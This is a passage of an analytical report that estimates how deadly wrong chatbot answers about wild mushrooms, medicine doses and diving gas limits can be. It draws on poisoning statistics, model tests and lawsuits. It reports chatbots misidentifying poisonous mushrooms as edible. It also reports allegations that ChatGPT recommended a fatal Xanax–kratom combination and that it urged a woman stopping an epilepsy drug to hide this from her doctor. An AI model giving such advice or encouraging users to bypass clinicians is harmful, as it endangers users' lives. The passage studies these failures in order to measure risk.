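Children under six made up 62% of the national exposures, and many of them probably took one bite of a mushroom growing on a lawn. Overall, 86% of the national exposures caused no harm or only minor harm. But the California investigators counted only people who went into hospital within a week of the meal and showed signs of liver injury, so they would have left out someone who ate a death cap and had only a stomach ache.

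Which figure to use depends on the error. If a chatbot calls a death cap edible and the user eats a plateful, the California figure is much closer to the real risk. That figure is far too high for poisonous mushrooms in general, because many species only cause vomiting. A tester who counted every time a chatbot called a poisonous mushroom edible and multiplied by 10% would predict too many deaths.

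The sample is also small. Four of the 39 patients died, so the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. All of the patients had hospital care, and the three who received transplants might well have died without it. Counting them as deaths would raise the rate to 18%. The amount eaten matters too, but even a small amount can be dangerous. One of the men who died ate 20 mushrooms and another ate a single large one, while a man who ate half a mushroom survived with severe liver damage.

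Brandecker and colleagues don't name any AI tool as a cause of the outbreak. Many of the patients had previously gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, and one man who died had eaten such mushrooms in Mexico. The outbreak shows what happens when somebody mistakes a death cap for an edible species, but not how often a chatbot leads people to do so.

### Feeling better while the liver fails

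Brandecker and colleagues divide amatoxin poisoning into three phases. In the first, stomach pain, vomiting and diarrhoea begin, often more than six hours after the meal, and blood tests may still look normal. In the second, 12 to 36 hours after the meal, tests show damage to the liver and kidneys, and the blood does not clot well. In the third, two to six days after the meal, the liver damage worsens and the liver may fail completely.

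This outline leaves out the two periods when a patient is most likely to be misled. Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026), in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, treat the time before any symptoms as a separate stage. It lasts eight to ten hours on average and occasionally more than a day, long enough for people to forget the mushrooms or blame another meal. They also describe an apparent recovery, in which the vomiting and diarrhoea fade while the liver damage continues. Patients will naturally take this relief as a sign that they are getting better.

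Doctors can make the same mistake. In California, a 29-year-old man went to an emergency department after eating 20 mushrooms from a local forest. The staff diagnosed gastroenteritis, an ordinary stomach infection, and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later. Dimitrova and colleagues warn of this error and describe a Chinese study in which doctors assessing mushroom patients missed about one in seven of the people they were trying to identify (a sensitivity of 86%).

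A wrong answer from a chatbot could make that error more likely. Doctors can miss amatoxin poisoning if they don't learn that the patient ate wild mushrooms, and a person who believes the mushrooms were shiitake has little reason to mention them. The California health department tells people to get help before symptoms start, because treatment is harder afterward. Only someone who already doubts the mushroom will do that, so the wrong answer would also waste the silent period before symptoms.

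The California records allow a rough estimate of how many patients arrive too late for early treatment. For 17 of the first 26 patients, the records give the time between first symptoms and arrival at an emergency department. The median is 20 hours and the range is 8 to 96. The estimate assumes that each of these patients felt well for nine hours after the meal. If the window for early treatment closes 24 hours after the meal, 11 of the 17 (65%) missed it. If it closes at 36 hours, four missed it, and if it closes at 12, all 17 did.

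Nobody knows exactly when that window ends. A brother and sister who waited four days recovered, while a man who arrived nine hours after his first symptoms died. The sample probably overstates how late patients arrive, because it would leave out anyone whom early treatment had saved from liver injury. The United States has no approved drug for amatoxin poisoning and no standard course of treatment. Doctors give intravenous fluids and a mixture of drugs supported by limited evidence. One of these drugs, silibinin, is experimental, and hospitals don't routinely stock it.

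Other mushrooms act much faster. The fool's funnel contains muscarine, a poison that usually takes effect within 30 minutes to two hours and can kill by obstructing breathing and slowing the heart. Despite this difference, it makes more sense to rank wild mushrooms as one topic, with a wide range for timing, than to give the fool's funnel a separate entry. A person holding an unknown mushroom can't tell which entry would apply, and neither can a developer deciding what the chatbot should say to them.

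### Apps, chatbots and a shiitake that wasn't

People have worried about AI errors on mushrooms for several years. Fortune (2023) reported on AI-written foraging guides for sale on Amazon. In 2024, a chatbot called FungiFriend was added to a Facebook group for foragers and gave tips on cooking a poisonous species.

Phone apps that identify mushrooms came earlier. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) describes a test of three of them on photos of 78 specimens from Victoria, Australia. The best, Picture Mushroom, identified 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. The other two each identified 35% of all specimens. Mushroom Identificator recognised only 30% of the poisonous mushrooms but did best on death caps, getting 67% right, a result that a single score for poisonous species would have hidden.

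In 2026 the journal *npj Science of Food* published a test of 12 tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. One result identified a mushroom as an apple, an error too obvious to cause harm. The newspaper also points out that these apps calculate a list of probabilities but show the user only a single name, which makes an uncertain guess look certain.

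In September 2026, the technology company Quesma ran two tests that separated dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. It reported the results on its own blog, but it published the code, the list of photos and every model's answer for the first test, so anyone can check those results. The first test used 1,040 photos of 55 species from a Danish collection whose labels experts had verified, in some cases by DNA sequencing. The models had to return five Latin names, most likely first, and nothing else. Across all the models, accuracy was much lower for some deadly species than for others.

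| Deadly species | Identified correctly | Mistaken for an edible species | A common edible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |

The models differed widely too. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the most accurate, named an edible species for about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms. Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller model, did so for more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 looked safe mainly because it often declined to guess. Telling the models that a photo came from Denmark didn't help.

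These figures are less alarming than they sound, because no model in this test said that a mushroom was safe. Quesma inferred that from the Latin name, and the instructions left no room for a warning. In the second test, Quesma showed nine models 360 photos of 19 poisonous species, asked what each mushroom was and let them answer freely. Only one of the 3,240 answers named an edible species without any warning. Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook a brown roll-rim, which can kill, for a shiitake. Quesma lists four other serious errors that came with only partial cautions. Claude Fable 5.1 made two on the chestnut dapperling, and Claude Sonnet 5 made two on the yellow knight, which some countries consider edible and others deadly.

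The improvement came from the warnings. Quesma found that the models' guesses were no more accurate when they could answer freely, and those of three models were noticeably worse. A developer who builds an app on one of these models and asks it only for a name would remove those warnings, and the user would have no way of knowing.

The brown roll-rim photo also shows why a second opinion from another chatbot may be worthless. Quesma printed answers from eight models. All eight named an edible species, and five said shiitake, though seven of the eight added a warning. A user who asked a second chatbot would quite likely have heard the same wrong name and taken it as confirmation. With the hemlock photo, the answers disagreed, so asking again exposed the error.

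For someone deciding what to cook, a model that requests more evidence may be safer than one that identifies more mushrooms. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified 64% of the poisonous mushrooms in the free-answer test, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. But all of Astra's wrong answers included a request for more evidence, such as a photo of the underside or a spore print (the pattern that a cap leaves on paper). The same was true of 81% of Gemini's wrong answers.

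One unwarned error in 3,240 answers is reassuring, but with large reservations. The answers came from nine models given the same 360 photos, so they weren't independent, and a few dozen harder photos could change the rate a lot. The first test had at most 20 photos of each species. Quesma asked for the mushroom's name but not whether it was edible, which is the most important question here. A hungry user might ask that next, then ask again in the hope of a better answer, as the woman with the hemlock did. Each test also used only one photo per answer, although careful identifiers want at least three and many experts would refuse to judge from one.

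Counting warnings is also a poor way to judge their quality. Several models misidentified a death cap, photographed from above, as a brittlegill, a group that includes many edible species. They then mentioned a test that foragers use on brittlegills, nibbling a piece and spitting it out. The same replies told the user not to eat the mushroom based on a photo, so they all counted as including a warning.

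### What an ordinary person can see in a photo

Someone who already recognises a death cap can reject an answer that calls it edible. Schanz and Remmele (2026), in *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, measured how many Germans could do that. They showed photos of 12 native species to 747 adults, whom they had recruited to resemble the population, and asked whether each was edible, inedible or poisonous, or unknown. Participants gave the right answer 36.0% of the time. Only 11.2% were wrong or unsure about the fly agaric, with its famous red cap and white spots, but 67.9% were wrong or unsure about the death cap. (The paper's discussion section describes that group as people who judged the death cap edible, which overstates the result, because the figure includes everyone who didn't know.)

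So about 32% of adults had grounds to reject a wrong answer about a death cap. The share is probably lower among people who ask a chatbot. When participants gave a verdict, they were right 72.8% of the time, which implies that they gave none in about half of all cases. People would be most likely to ask a chatbot in those cases, and they would have nothing to compare its answer with. A confident reply might also change the minds of some who had been right. But 45% of the participants had gathered mushrooms before, and they were better at judging edibility, so a survey of foragers alone might find a larger share who could catch the error.

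Victoria's health department says no home test can distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. In the hemlock case, looking at the stem was enough to raise suspicion. A death cap also has distinctive features, including a sac at the base of the stem, but a beginner may leave the base in the ground.

People who can't see the error themselves depend on the warning. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* describes a user who asked Doubao, a Douyin Group chatbot, to identify wild mushrooms. Doubao got it wrong but gave explicit warnings, which the user seems to have ignored. The user ate the mushroom and suffered acute kidney failure.

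The evidence for this case is thin, because an AI system wrote the OECD's summary from news reports. Qianlong's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a man in Zhejiang province went into intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown after an AI tool declared his mushroom non-toxic. The article mentions no warning and doesn't name the tool, so these may be two cases or one. If there was only one, the reply may have contained both a reassuring name and a caution, and the man acted on the name. Quesma would have counted that as a warned answer, so the rate of unwarned errors is a minimum for the rate of errors that can hurt someone.

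Qianlong's writer also gave one mushroom photo to several AI tools. The identifications differed, but every tool added safety advice, much as in Quesma's test. The same article describes a woman in Hong Kong who found a strange crab in her family's dinner. An AI tool identified it as highly poisonous, and she threw out the whole dish. If the tool had been wrong, she would have lost only a meal, so it is reasonable to act on an answer of "poisonous" while ignoring one of "edible".

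South Korea's Rural Development Administration and Korea Forest Service have also told people not to rely on AI to judge whether a wild mushroom is edible, according to OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*. The agencies have confirmed only 17% of the country's native mushroom species as edible. Sina's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026) reported in July that Chinese disease-control offices had given similar warnings after poisonings in several places.

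French authorities have gone furthest, telling people outright not to use recognition apps. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) links this instruction to 211 poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026), published on 21 October, reports that ANSES, the French food safety agency, had counted 700 poisonings nationwide since September. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French poison specialists suspect AI identification caused the increase.

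They may be right, but these totals can't confirm it. A wet autumn brings up more mushrooms and draws more people out to pick them. Boursorama (2026) reported that AI answers have prompted anxious people to call French poison centres since the summer, and some of those calls may also be about mushroom meals that would once have gone unreported. It would help to know how many of the 700 had asked an app or a chatbot before eating, and what answer they got.

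The advice is sound even if AI caused none of the French cases. It doesn't depend on people spotting a bad identification, which most can't do. Its weakness is that it has to reach them before they eat, and the chatbot is better placed than a ministry to deliver it then.

### The scores

These scores are for a person who eats a meal of mushrooms containing amatoxins because an AI answer listed them as edible and included no warning.

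| Measure | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Deadliness: share who die | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 1 in 4 |
| Lay detectability: share who notice before eating | 20% | 5% to 35% |
| Timing: share who miss early treatment | 65% | 25% to nearly 100% |

The deadliness score is the most reliable of the three, since the California outbreak and decades of earlier cases roughly agree. It is based on hospital patients and would be higher for people who stay at home. For poisonous mushrooms of every kind, a reasonable guess is about one in 100, which is roughly midway on a logarithmic scale between the California rate and the national rate excluding young children.

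The timing score depends on the assumed 24-hour window and on data from 17 patients. It would be much worse for the fool's funnel, which can cause serious harm before many people could reach a hospital. It also overlaps with the deadliness score, because the one in 10 who died include people who arrived late. Multiplying the two scores would count the same delay twice.

The detectability score has the weakest evidence of the three. Its 20% is a judgement, set lower than the 32% of Germans who recognised the death cap, since people who ask a chatbot probably know less about mushrooms. Nobody has shown laypeople a confident answer that calls a death cap edible and asked what they would do. A study of 400 people, using mostly Quesma's photos and answers, would be enough to replace the guess with a measurement.

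## Medicine and drug doses, scored on all three measures

People who ask about a medicine usually need to take it, whereas someone who asks about a wild mushroom can throw it away. A chatbot is therefore rarely right to advise against taking the medicine, and has to get the dose right. In 2022, American poison centres took 9,471 requests for dosage information and 22,574 about drug interactions, according to Gummin and colleagues.

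### One syrup in two strengths

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common medicine for pain and fever. A usual dose for a child is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 12 kg child needs 15 × 12 = 180 mg. British pharmacies sell a syrup for young children with 120 mg in every 5 mL, so that dose is 7.5 mL. They also sell a stronger syrup, with 250 mg in every 5 mL, for children aged six and over. The strength of the usual American syrup is between the two.

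| Syrup | Paracetamol in 7.5 mL | Right amount for a 12 kg child |
|---|---|---|
| 120 mg per 5 mL | 180 mg | 7.5 mL |
| 160 mg per 5 mL (American) | 240 mg | 5.6 mL |
| 250 mg per 5 mL | 375 mg | 3.6 mL |

Suppose the parent of a feverish two-year-old has only an older brother's bottle of stronger syrup. The parent asks a chatbot how many millilitres to give a 12 kg child. The chatbot assumes the weaker syrup and answers "7.5 mL". The child gets 375 mg, about twice the right dose.

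The parent is unlikely to notice the mistake. Redoing the arithmetic gives the same answer, because it is correct for the other bottle. A spoon and a half of syrup is an ordinary amount to give a child, and afterwards the fever goes down. The label says the syrup is for older children, and a parent who rereads it might stop. But the parent may have asked the chatbot because the label gave no dose for a two-year-old.

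One double dose is unlikely to hurt a healthy child, but four a day for several days could injure the liver. A tenfold error would be more dangerous but easier to notice with a syrup, because 75 mL is obviously too much for a toddler. It would be harder to notice with a concentrated liquid, where the right dose might be 0.4 mL and the wrong one 4 mL, because both would fit in a small syringe.

American manufacturers removed much of this risk in 2011, when they moved to a single, weaker strength of children's paracetamol syrup. A chatbot's assumption about strength does less harm in a country that sells only one. Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission*, found that the rate of hospital admissions among children under six for medicine errors outside healthcare facilities rose until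 2011, then fell by 31% by 2024. The syrup change can't explain the whole fall, because better measuring devices and advice against giving young children cough medicines came in around the same time.

### Four other ways to get a dose wrong

**Wrong weight.** A child of 12 kg weighs about 26 pounds. If a parent types "26" and the chatbot takes it as kilograms, it will recommend 390 mg instead of 180 mg. If it also assumed the weaker syrup, it would recommend 16 mL, and a parent with the stronger syrup would give about four and a half times the right dose.

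Many people with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take a low dose of methotrexate once a week. Taking that dose every day gives them seven times the intended amount, which can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells. An AI answer may give the right number of tablets but leave out the word "weekly", and patients may not notice because most are used to taking tablets every day.

Many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol. An adult already taking the maximum dose of paracetamol tablets could ask whether a hot lemon drink for flu is all right as well. If they took the full dose on each label, they could reach twice the daily limit.

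**Dangerous combinations.** Opioid painkillers, many sleeping pills and alcohol all slow breathing. A dose of one that is safe by itself can kill when taken with another, and readers won't see the danger unless they know about the interaction.

Poison centres record what went wrong in each therapeutic error, their term for an accidental departure from the proper use of a medicine. Their categories only roughly match these types.

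| What went wrong, 2022 | Cases | Share involving under-sixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength or form given | 6,651 | 51% |
| Confused units | 6,299 | 54% |
| Tenfold dose | 2,021 | 63% |
| Doses too close together | 36,742 | 16% |
| Two products with the same ingredient | 8,029 | 9% |
| Drug interaction | 5,465 | 6% |

Gummin and colleagues list no separate category for a wrong weight or for a weekly medicine taken daily. Those cases are probably among the 54,386 coded as "other incorrect dose". The most common error, with 102,145 cases, was accidentally taking or giving a medicine twice. Chatbots don't cause people to forget an earlier dose, but people may well ask one what to do after a double dose.

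### How often medicine errors kill

Medicine errors are very common and seldom fatal. Nuguri and colleagues report 361,402 therapeutic errors for 2024, with 46 deaths, or about one death in 7,900 errors. The 2022 figures from Gummin and colleagues give a rate of one in 9,000. The death rate is similar for diabetes medicines. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* counts 157,623 errors outside healthcare facilities between 2000 and 2021, with 17 deaths, or one in 9,300. Insulin had the highest rate of serious outcomes, but ten of the 17 deaths involved metformin, a common diabetes tablet.

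That average includes a great many people who took a second vitamin or a second blood-pressure tablet and felt nothing. Nuguri and colleagues studied the serious end, the 115,071 errors outside healthcare facilities that put someone in hospital between 2000 and 2024. Of those patients, 745 died, or one in 154. (For 311 of the deaths, reviewers couldn't tell how far the medicine was responsible. Without them the figure is one in 265.)

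The two rates are consistent. About one therapeutic error in 50 led to a hospital admission in 2024, and multiplying that rate by one in 154 gives about one in 7,700.

The death rate that best fits a chatbot's error depends on how large the error is and who follows it. Errors by pharmacists, nurses and other health professionals are the closest match in these records, because the patient did what a trusted source said. They caused 8.2% of the hospital admissions but 13.7% of the deaths, or about one death in 92 admissions. Trust doesn't necessarily explain the difference, since the patients may have been sicker or the drugs stronger. But it could still contribute, because people following instructions have no reason to check for a mistake, whereas someone who forgets having already taken a tablet may notice the gap in the packet.

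Painkillers were involved in 18% of the admissions and 41% of the deaths, with about one death for every 69 painkiller admissions. Nuguri and colleagues don't separate paracetamol from opioids, so this rate is not an estimate for either. Cancer drugs, a group that would normally include methotrexate, accounted for 29 deaths.

The age pattern was the reverse of what the syrup example might suggest.

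| Age | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Admissions per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 9,967 | 34 | 290 |
| 6–19 | 13,575 | 15 | 900 |
| 20–49 | 25,516 | 132 | 190 |
| 50–69 | 32,324 | 210 | 150 |
| Over 69 | 32,564 | 352 | 93 |

Older people take more medicines at once, so they have more chances to combine two that harmfully interact. Among older children, errors are frequent but rarely serious. *2000 to 2023 Saw Rise in Pediatric Exposure to Medications, Supplements* describes a study by Ruge and colleagues in which therapeutic errors made up 48.6% of 6- to 12-year-olds' exposures to medicines, supplements and psychoactive drugs.

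The number of young children who die from painkillers is a poor basis for scoring questions about children's doses. The National Capital Poison Center counts 84 deaths of under-sixes involving painkillers between 2020 and 2024, more than for any other kind of substance. But therapeutic errors with all medicines killed only 34 hospitalised children of that age in 25 years, so most of the 84 must have come to the drug some other way, such as by finding it.

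### The quiet first day of a paracetamol overdose

A paracetamol overdose damages the liver over several days. During the first day, a person may feel sick or feel nothing. On the second and third days, pain can appear under the right ribs and blood tests show liver damage, though any early nausea may have passed. Liver failure, if it comes, is usually at its worst three to four days after the overdose.

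The antidote acetylcysteine protects the liver almost completely when a patient gets it within about eight hours of a single acetaminophen overdose. It still helps later, but less. Nuguri and colleagues' data include nearly 10,000 hospital patients who received it after a medicine error.

Most people still feel well when the eight hours run out. As a rough illustration, suppose nobody suspects anything for 12 hours, and people then take another 12 hours on average to reach a hospital. Everyone would miss the eight-hour window. Even if treatment within 24 hours is good enough, 37% would arrive too late.

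Doses that add up over several days are harder still, because there is no single moment to count from. The symptoms of poisoning also look like the illness being treated. A person with flu who has taken tablets and hot lemon drinks since Monday expects to feel sick and tired by Thursday anyway.

Other errors cause harm at very different speeds. Methotrexate taken daily may cause mouth ulcers, fever or bruising after a week or so, leaving several days when a pharmacist, a repeat prescription or a blood test could reveal the mistake. A combination of sedatives can stop breathing within hours. The first symptom is sleepiness, so the victim is often asleep when treatment becomes urgent, and survival depends on whether somebody else is there.

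The questions people ask after taking a dose are therefore unusually important for medicines. "I've taken too many paracetamol but I feel fine" describes an emergency, and a chatbot that judges urgency by symptoms would tend to underestimate it. The ChatGPT Health triage study included no overdose cases.

### What tests of chatbots show

The best evidence on ordinary medical questions comes from Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. Between September and December 2024, they asked four chatbots, through their public websites, 222 questions that people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Fifteen doctors judged the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one. An answer was "unsafe" if acting on any part of it could harm the patient, and "problematic"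 if it was worse than a specialist's written reply would be.

| Model | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between Claude's and Llama's |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (with a few answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Few of the questions were about doses, but many of the mistakes resemble the syrup mistake. The most common fault was failing to ask for a fact that would change the answer. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby without asking its age, though water can kill a young infant. Llama wrote that most painkillers are safe while breastfeeding, but opioids can pass to the baby and slow its breathing. Gemini recommended potassium-rich food for high blood pressure, but potassium can stop the heart of someone with kidney disease.

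Draelos and colleagues calculate that if 43 million Americans put medical questions to chatbots, a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month. That rate is probably too high for medical questions in general, because they picked questions that ask for advice and left out those that only ask for facts. Only one doctor judged each answer, so a stricter or more lenient doctor could have changed the rates. An unsafe answer is also not necessarily fatal. For example, Llama's advice to put tea tree oil on the eyelids could damage an eye.

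The chatbots mostly failed on different questions, with correlations of only 0.26 to 0.38 between their faults. All four gave problematic answers to nine questions and acceptable ones to 80. Asking a second chatbot about a medicine may therefore expose an error more often than it did with the brown roll-rim photo, though not if both assume the same wrong syrup.

Results on poisoning cases look much better. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* tested seven systems on 25 rare or difficult cases. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence each diagnosed 96% correctly, and the others, including Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and GPT 4.0, diagnosed 88% to 92% correctly. The best and worst systems differed by two cases. In an earlier test, *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios* (2024), GPT-4o averaged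 91% on ten simulated cases.

These results are limited evidence about parents asking for syrup doses. The seven-model test used standardised patient descriptions, whereas a parent may not know which facts matter. Identifying a poison is also a different skill from working out the right dose of a drug. GPT 4.0 sometimes gave specific doses of drugs or antidotes that needed careful checking. Gemini was among the best at diagnosis but was one of two systems more prone to unsupported recommendations. Unlike a doctor, a person at home may have nothing to check a dose against before giving it.

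Newer models probably do better, though the evidence comes from related tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was far less likely than GPT-4o to repeat potentially fatal steps that researchers gave both models. All four models that Draelos and colleagues tested are now old, and GPT 4.0 was already old when the seven-model results appeared in May 2026. Better scores on HealthBench are weak evidence of safer doses, because that test detected wrong doses barely better than chance. This is probably because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, HealthBench penalises an unsafe statement only if a clinician anticipated it for that question, and clinicians can't anticipate every wrong number.

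A direct test of doses would take little work, because testers could calculate the correct answers. They could vary the child's weight, the units, the strength of the syrup, the country and the other medicines in the house. An answer would pass if it gave the right volume for the syrup described, or asked for the strength when the question left it out.

### The Nelson lawsuit

Sam Nelson, the California teenager whose death Lassen News mentioned, was a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. He died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370*, which summarises SFGATE's reporting, says a toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax (a prescription sedative) and kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects).

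Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that after an updated model arrived in 2024, it began to suggest drugs and amounts suited to the experience he wanted. They also allege that it recommended combining Xanax with kratom on the day he died. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and want a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products.

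Press accounts of the complaint differ on whether Nelson asked about Xanax and whether ChatGPT warned him of the risk, both of which affect how the answer is classified. Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026) reports that Nelson, who felt sick after taking kratom, asked whether he could add Xanax, and that ChatGPT called the mixture potentially risky before giving doses. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports the allegation that ChatGPT suggested Xanax unprompted. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* says the advice came "without warning of risk".

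The accounts may be partly compatible. Engadget quotes the complaint as saying that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination "would likely kill him", which could be true even if it called the combination risky. But a tester counting unwarned errors would not count an answer that included the word "risky", even though such a warning offers little protection when a recommendation follows.

Nelson also seems to have trusted the chatbot unusually strongly. According to Ars Technica's *“Will I be OK?” Teen died after ChatGPT pushed deadly mix* (2026), when his mother questioned its reliability, he replied that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right". This is her account in a lawsuit, but it is consistent with the experiments on overreliance.

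OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told reporters that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that clinicians have helped it strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI removed the model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but its statement included no figure for how often the replacement models make the same kind of error. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in September that Nelson's mother had testified in the US Congress.

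A poison centre would probably have coded this death as intentional abuse, which would leave it out of the figures for medicine errors. About 1 in 290 abuse cases ended in death in 2022, some 30 times the rate for therapeutic errors. Many of those people knew the danger and took the drug anyway. But anyone who asks whether two drugs are safe together is trying to learn the danger, whatever their reason for taking them, so the low death rate for therapeutic errors understates the risk of wrong answers about combinations.

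### Stopping a medicine, and replacing salt

Advice on stopping a drug can also be wrong. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports a lawsuit filed on 27 October over the death of Bowen Wan, 31, who took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. According to the complaint, she feared the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews, and GPT-4o gave her a plan to taper off it in about 25 days. She died around 12 February 2026, about two days after the plan would have ended. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

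The schedule itself might have passed a test, since it took 25 days and the drug's American label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. If the allegations are true, the dangerous part was that ChatGPT helped her stop without a doctor. The complaint also alleges that it advised her not to tell her doctor at an appointment on 29 January and praised her for declining a blood test. Telling the doctor or having the test could have revealed the low dose while there were still two weeks to act.

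No court has ruled on any of this. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even if they take their medicine, though the lamotrigine level in Wan's blood was far below the usual range. OpenAI again replied that the version she used is no longer available.

The man with bromide poisoning also changed what he swallowed every day after consulting ChatGPT, but his case is much harder to judge than Nelson's. Nelson's mother read her son's conversations, and the lawsuit quotes them. Nobody has published the conversation about bromide, and the doctors who treated the man never saw it, so we don't know how he worded the question, whether the reply concerned food or cleaning, or whether it contained a warning. The doctors put their own test question to ChatGPT, which shows the kind of answer it could give, but the man may have read something different.

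Retellings of the case claim more than the evidence supports. Drummond writes that the man "was told" that sodium bromide was a good replacement for salt. That may have happened, but the doctors' report doesn't establish it. The case is sound evidence that a person can follow a mistaken idea about a daily dose for months without suspecting it, but it doesn't reliably show that a chatbot made a confident error.

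### The scores

Some parts of this topic are much deadlier than others, so a ranking needs to list them separately. The scores below apply to people who read a wrong answer that contains no warning. The first and last columns apply only to those who then act on it.

| Wrong answer | Share who die | Share who notice before acting | Share who miss early treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong syrup strength or weight | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 20% |
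| Paracetamol doses that add up | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Weekly medicine taken daily | 1 in 30 | 40% | 50% |
| Sedatives combined | 1 in 100 | 20% | 80% |
| **All dose questions together** | **1 in 1,000** | **25%** | **50%** |

For the topic as a whole, the plausible range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for deadliness, 10% to 45% for noticing, and 20% to 80% for timing. The deadliness score is about midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the death rate for all reported therapeutic errors and the rate for those that put someone in hospital. Records also give some support to the deadliness score for syrup. Poison centres logged at most 68,000 therapeutic errors among under-sixes in 2022, and two of those children died, but a parent following a wrong answer might repeat the dose for days. The other three deadliness scores are judgements, and the methotrexate score could easily be wrong by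 a factor of three either way.

The share of users who would notice each error is also a judgement. Methotrexate has the highest share because the pharmacy label should read "weekly". The syrup has a label too, but Nuguri and colleagues cite research in which 30% to 80% of children's medicine at home involved some error, partly because carers don't understand dosing by weight. Researchers could quickly measure the share for the syrup by handing parents a bottle of water with the stronger syrup's label, showing them the answer "7.5 mL", and counting how many draw it up.

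## Diving advice, scored on all three measures

A dive shop, a partner and a wrist computer can usually catch a wrong answer before it harms a scuba diver, whereas a parent can act on a wrong dose within a minute, with nobody else involved. Those safeguards greatly affect the score because some diving errors are almost impossible to notice and leave no time to correct them. The main questions are how deep a diver can go on a given gas, how fast to come up, and how long to wait before flying home.

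### Ten metres too deep

Pressure is about 1 bar at the surface and rises by another bar for every ten metres of water. A diver breathes gas at the surrounding pressure. The effect of each gas in the mix depends on its partial pressure, which is its share of the mix multiplied by the total pressure.

Air is 21% oxygen. Many divers use nitrox, which has more oxygen and less nitrogen, because it lets them stay down longer. But oxygen becomes toxic above a certain partial pressure and can cause a convulsion, often without warning. A common limit is 1.4 bar.

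At a depth of d metres, the total pressure is d/10 + 1. For a mix with 32% oxygen, the maximum depth is therefore

d = (1.4/0.32 − 1) × 10 = 33.75 m

The 1 in the formula is the atmospheric pressure at the surface. A chatbot that left it out would give a depth of 43.75 m, where the total pressure is 5.375 bar and the partial pressure of oxygen is 1.72 bar.

Both depths look equally plausible to a novice. Checking the calculation may not help either, because a user who also forgets to include surface pressure will multiply 4.375 by 0.32, get exactly 1.4 and feel reassured. An experienced diver might notice that 43.75 m is deeper than the usual recreational limit of 40 m.

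Forgetting the atmosphere adds ten metres whatever the mix, but it does more harm with richer mixes.

| Oxygen in the mix | Correct maximum depth | Depth if the atmosphere is left out | Oxygen pressure there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 33.75 m | 43.75 m | 1.72 bar |
| 36% | 28.9 m | 38.9 m | 1.76 bar |
| 50% | 18 m | 28 m | 1.90 bar |
| 100% | 4 m | 14 m | 2.40 bar |

With 36% oxygen, the wrong answer is less than 40 m, so even the experienced diver's clue disappears.

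Most people who spent a few minutes at 1.72 bar would probably come up unharmed, since the risk depends on time, effort and the individual. But a diver who convulses is likely to lose the mouthpiece and drown. A convulsing diver can't swim up or look for a second opinion, so there is no rescue window in which the victim can act.

### Bubbles, burst lungs and the flight home

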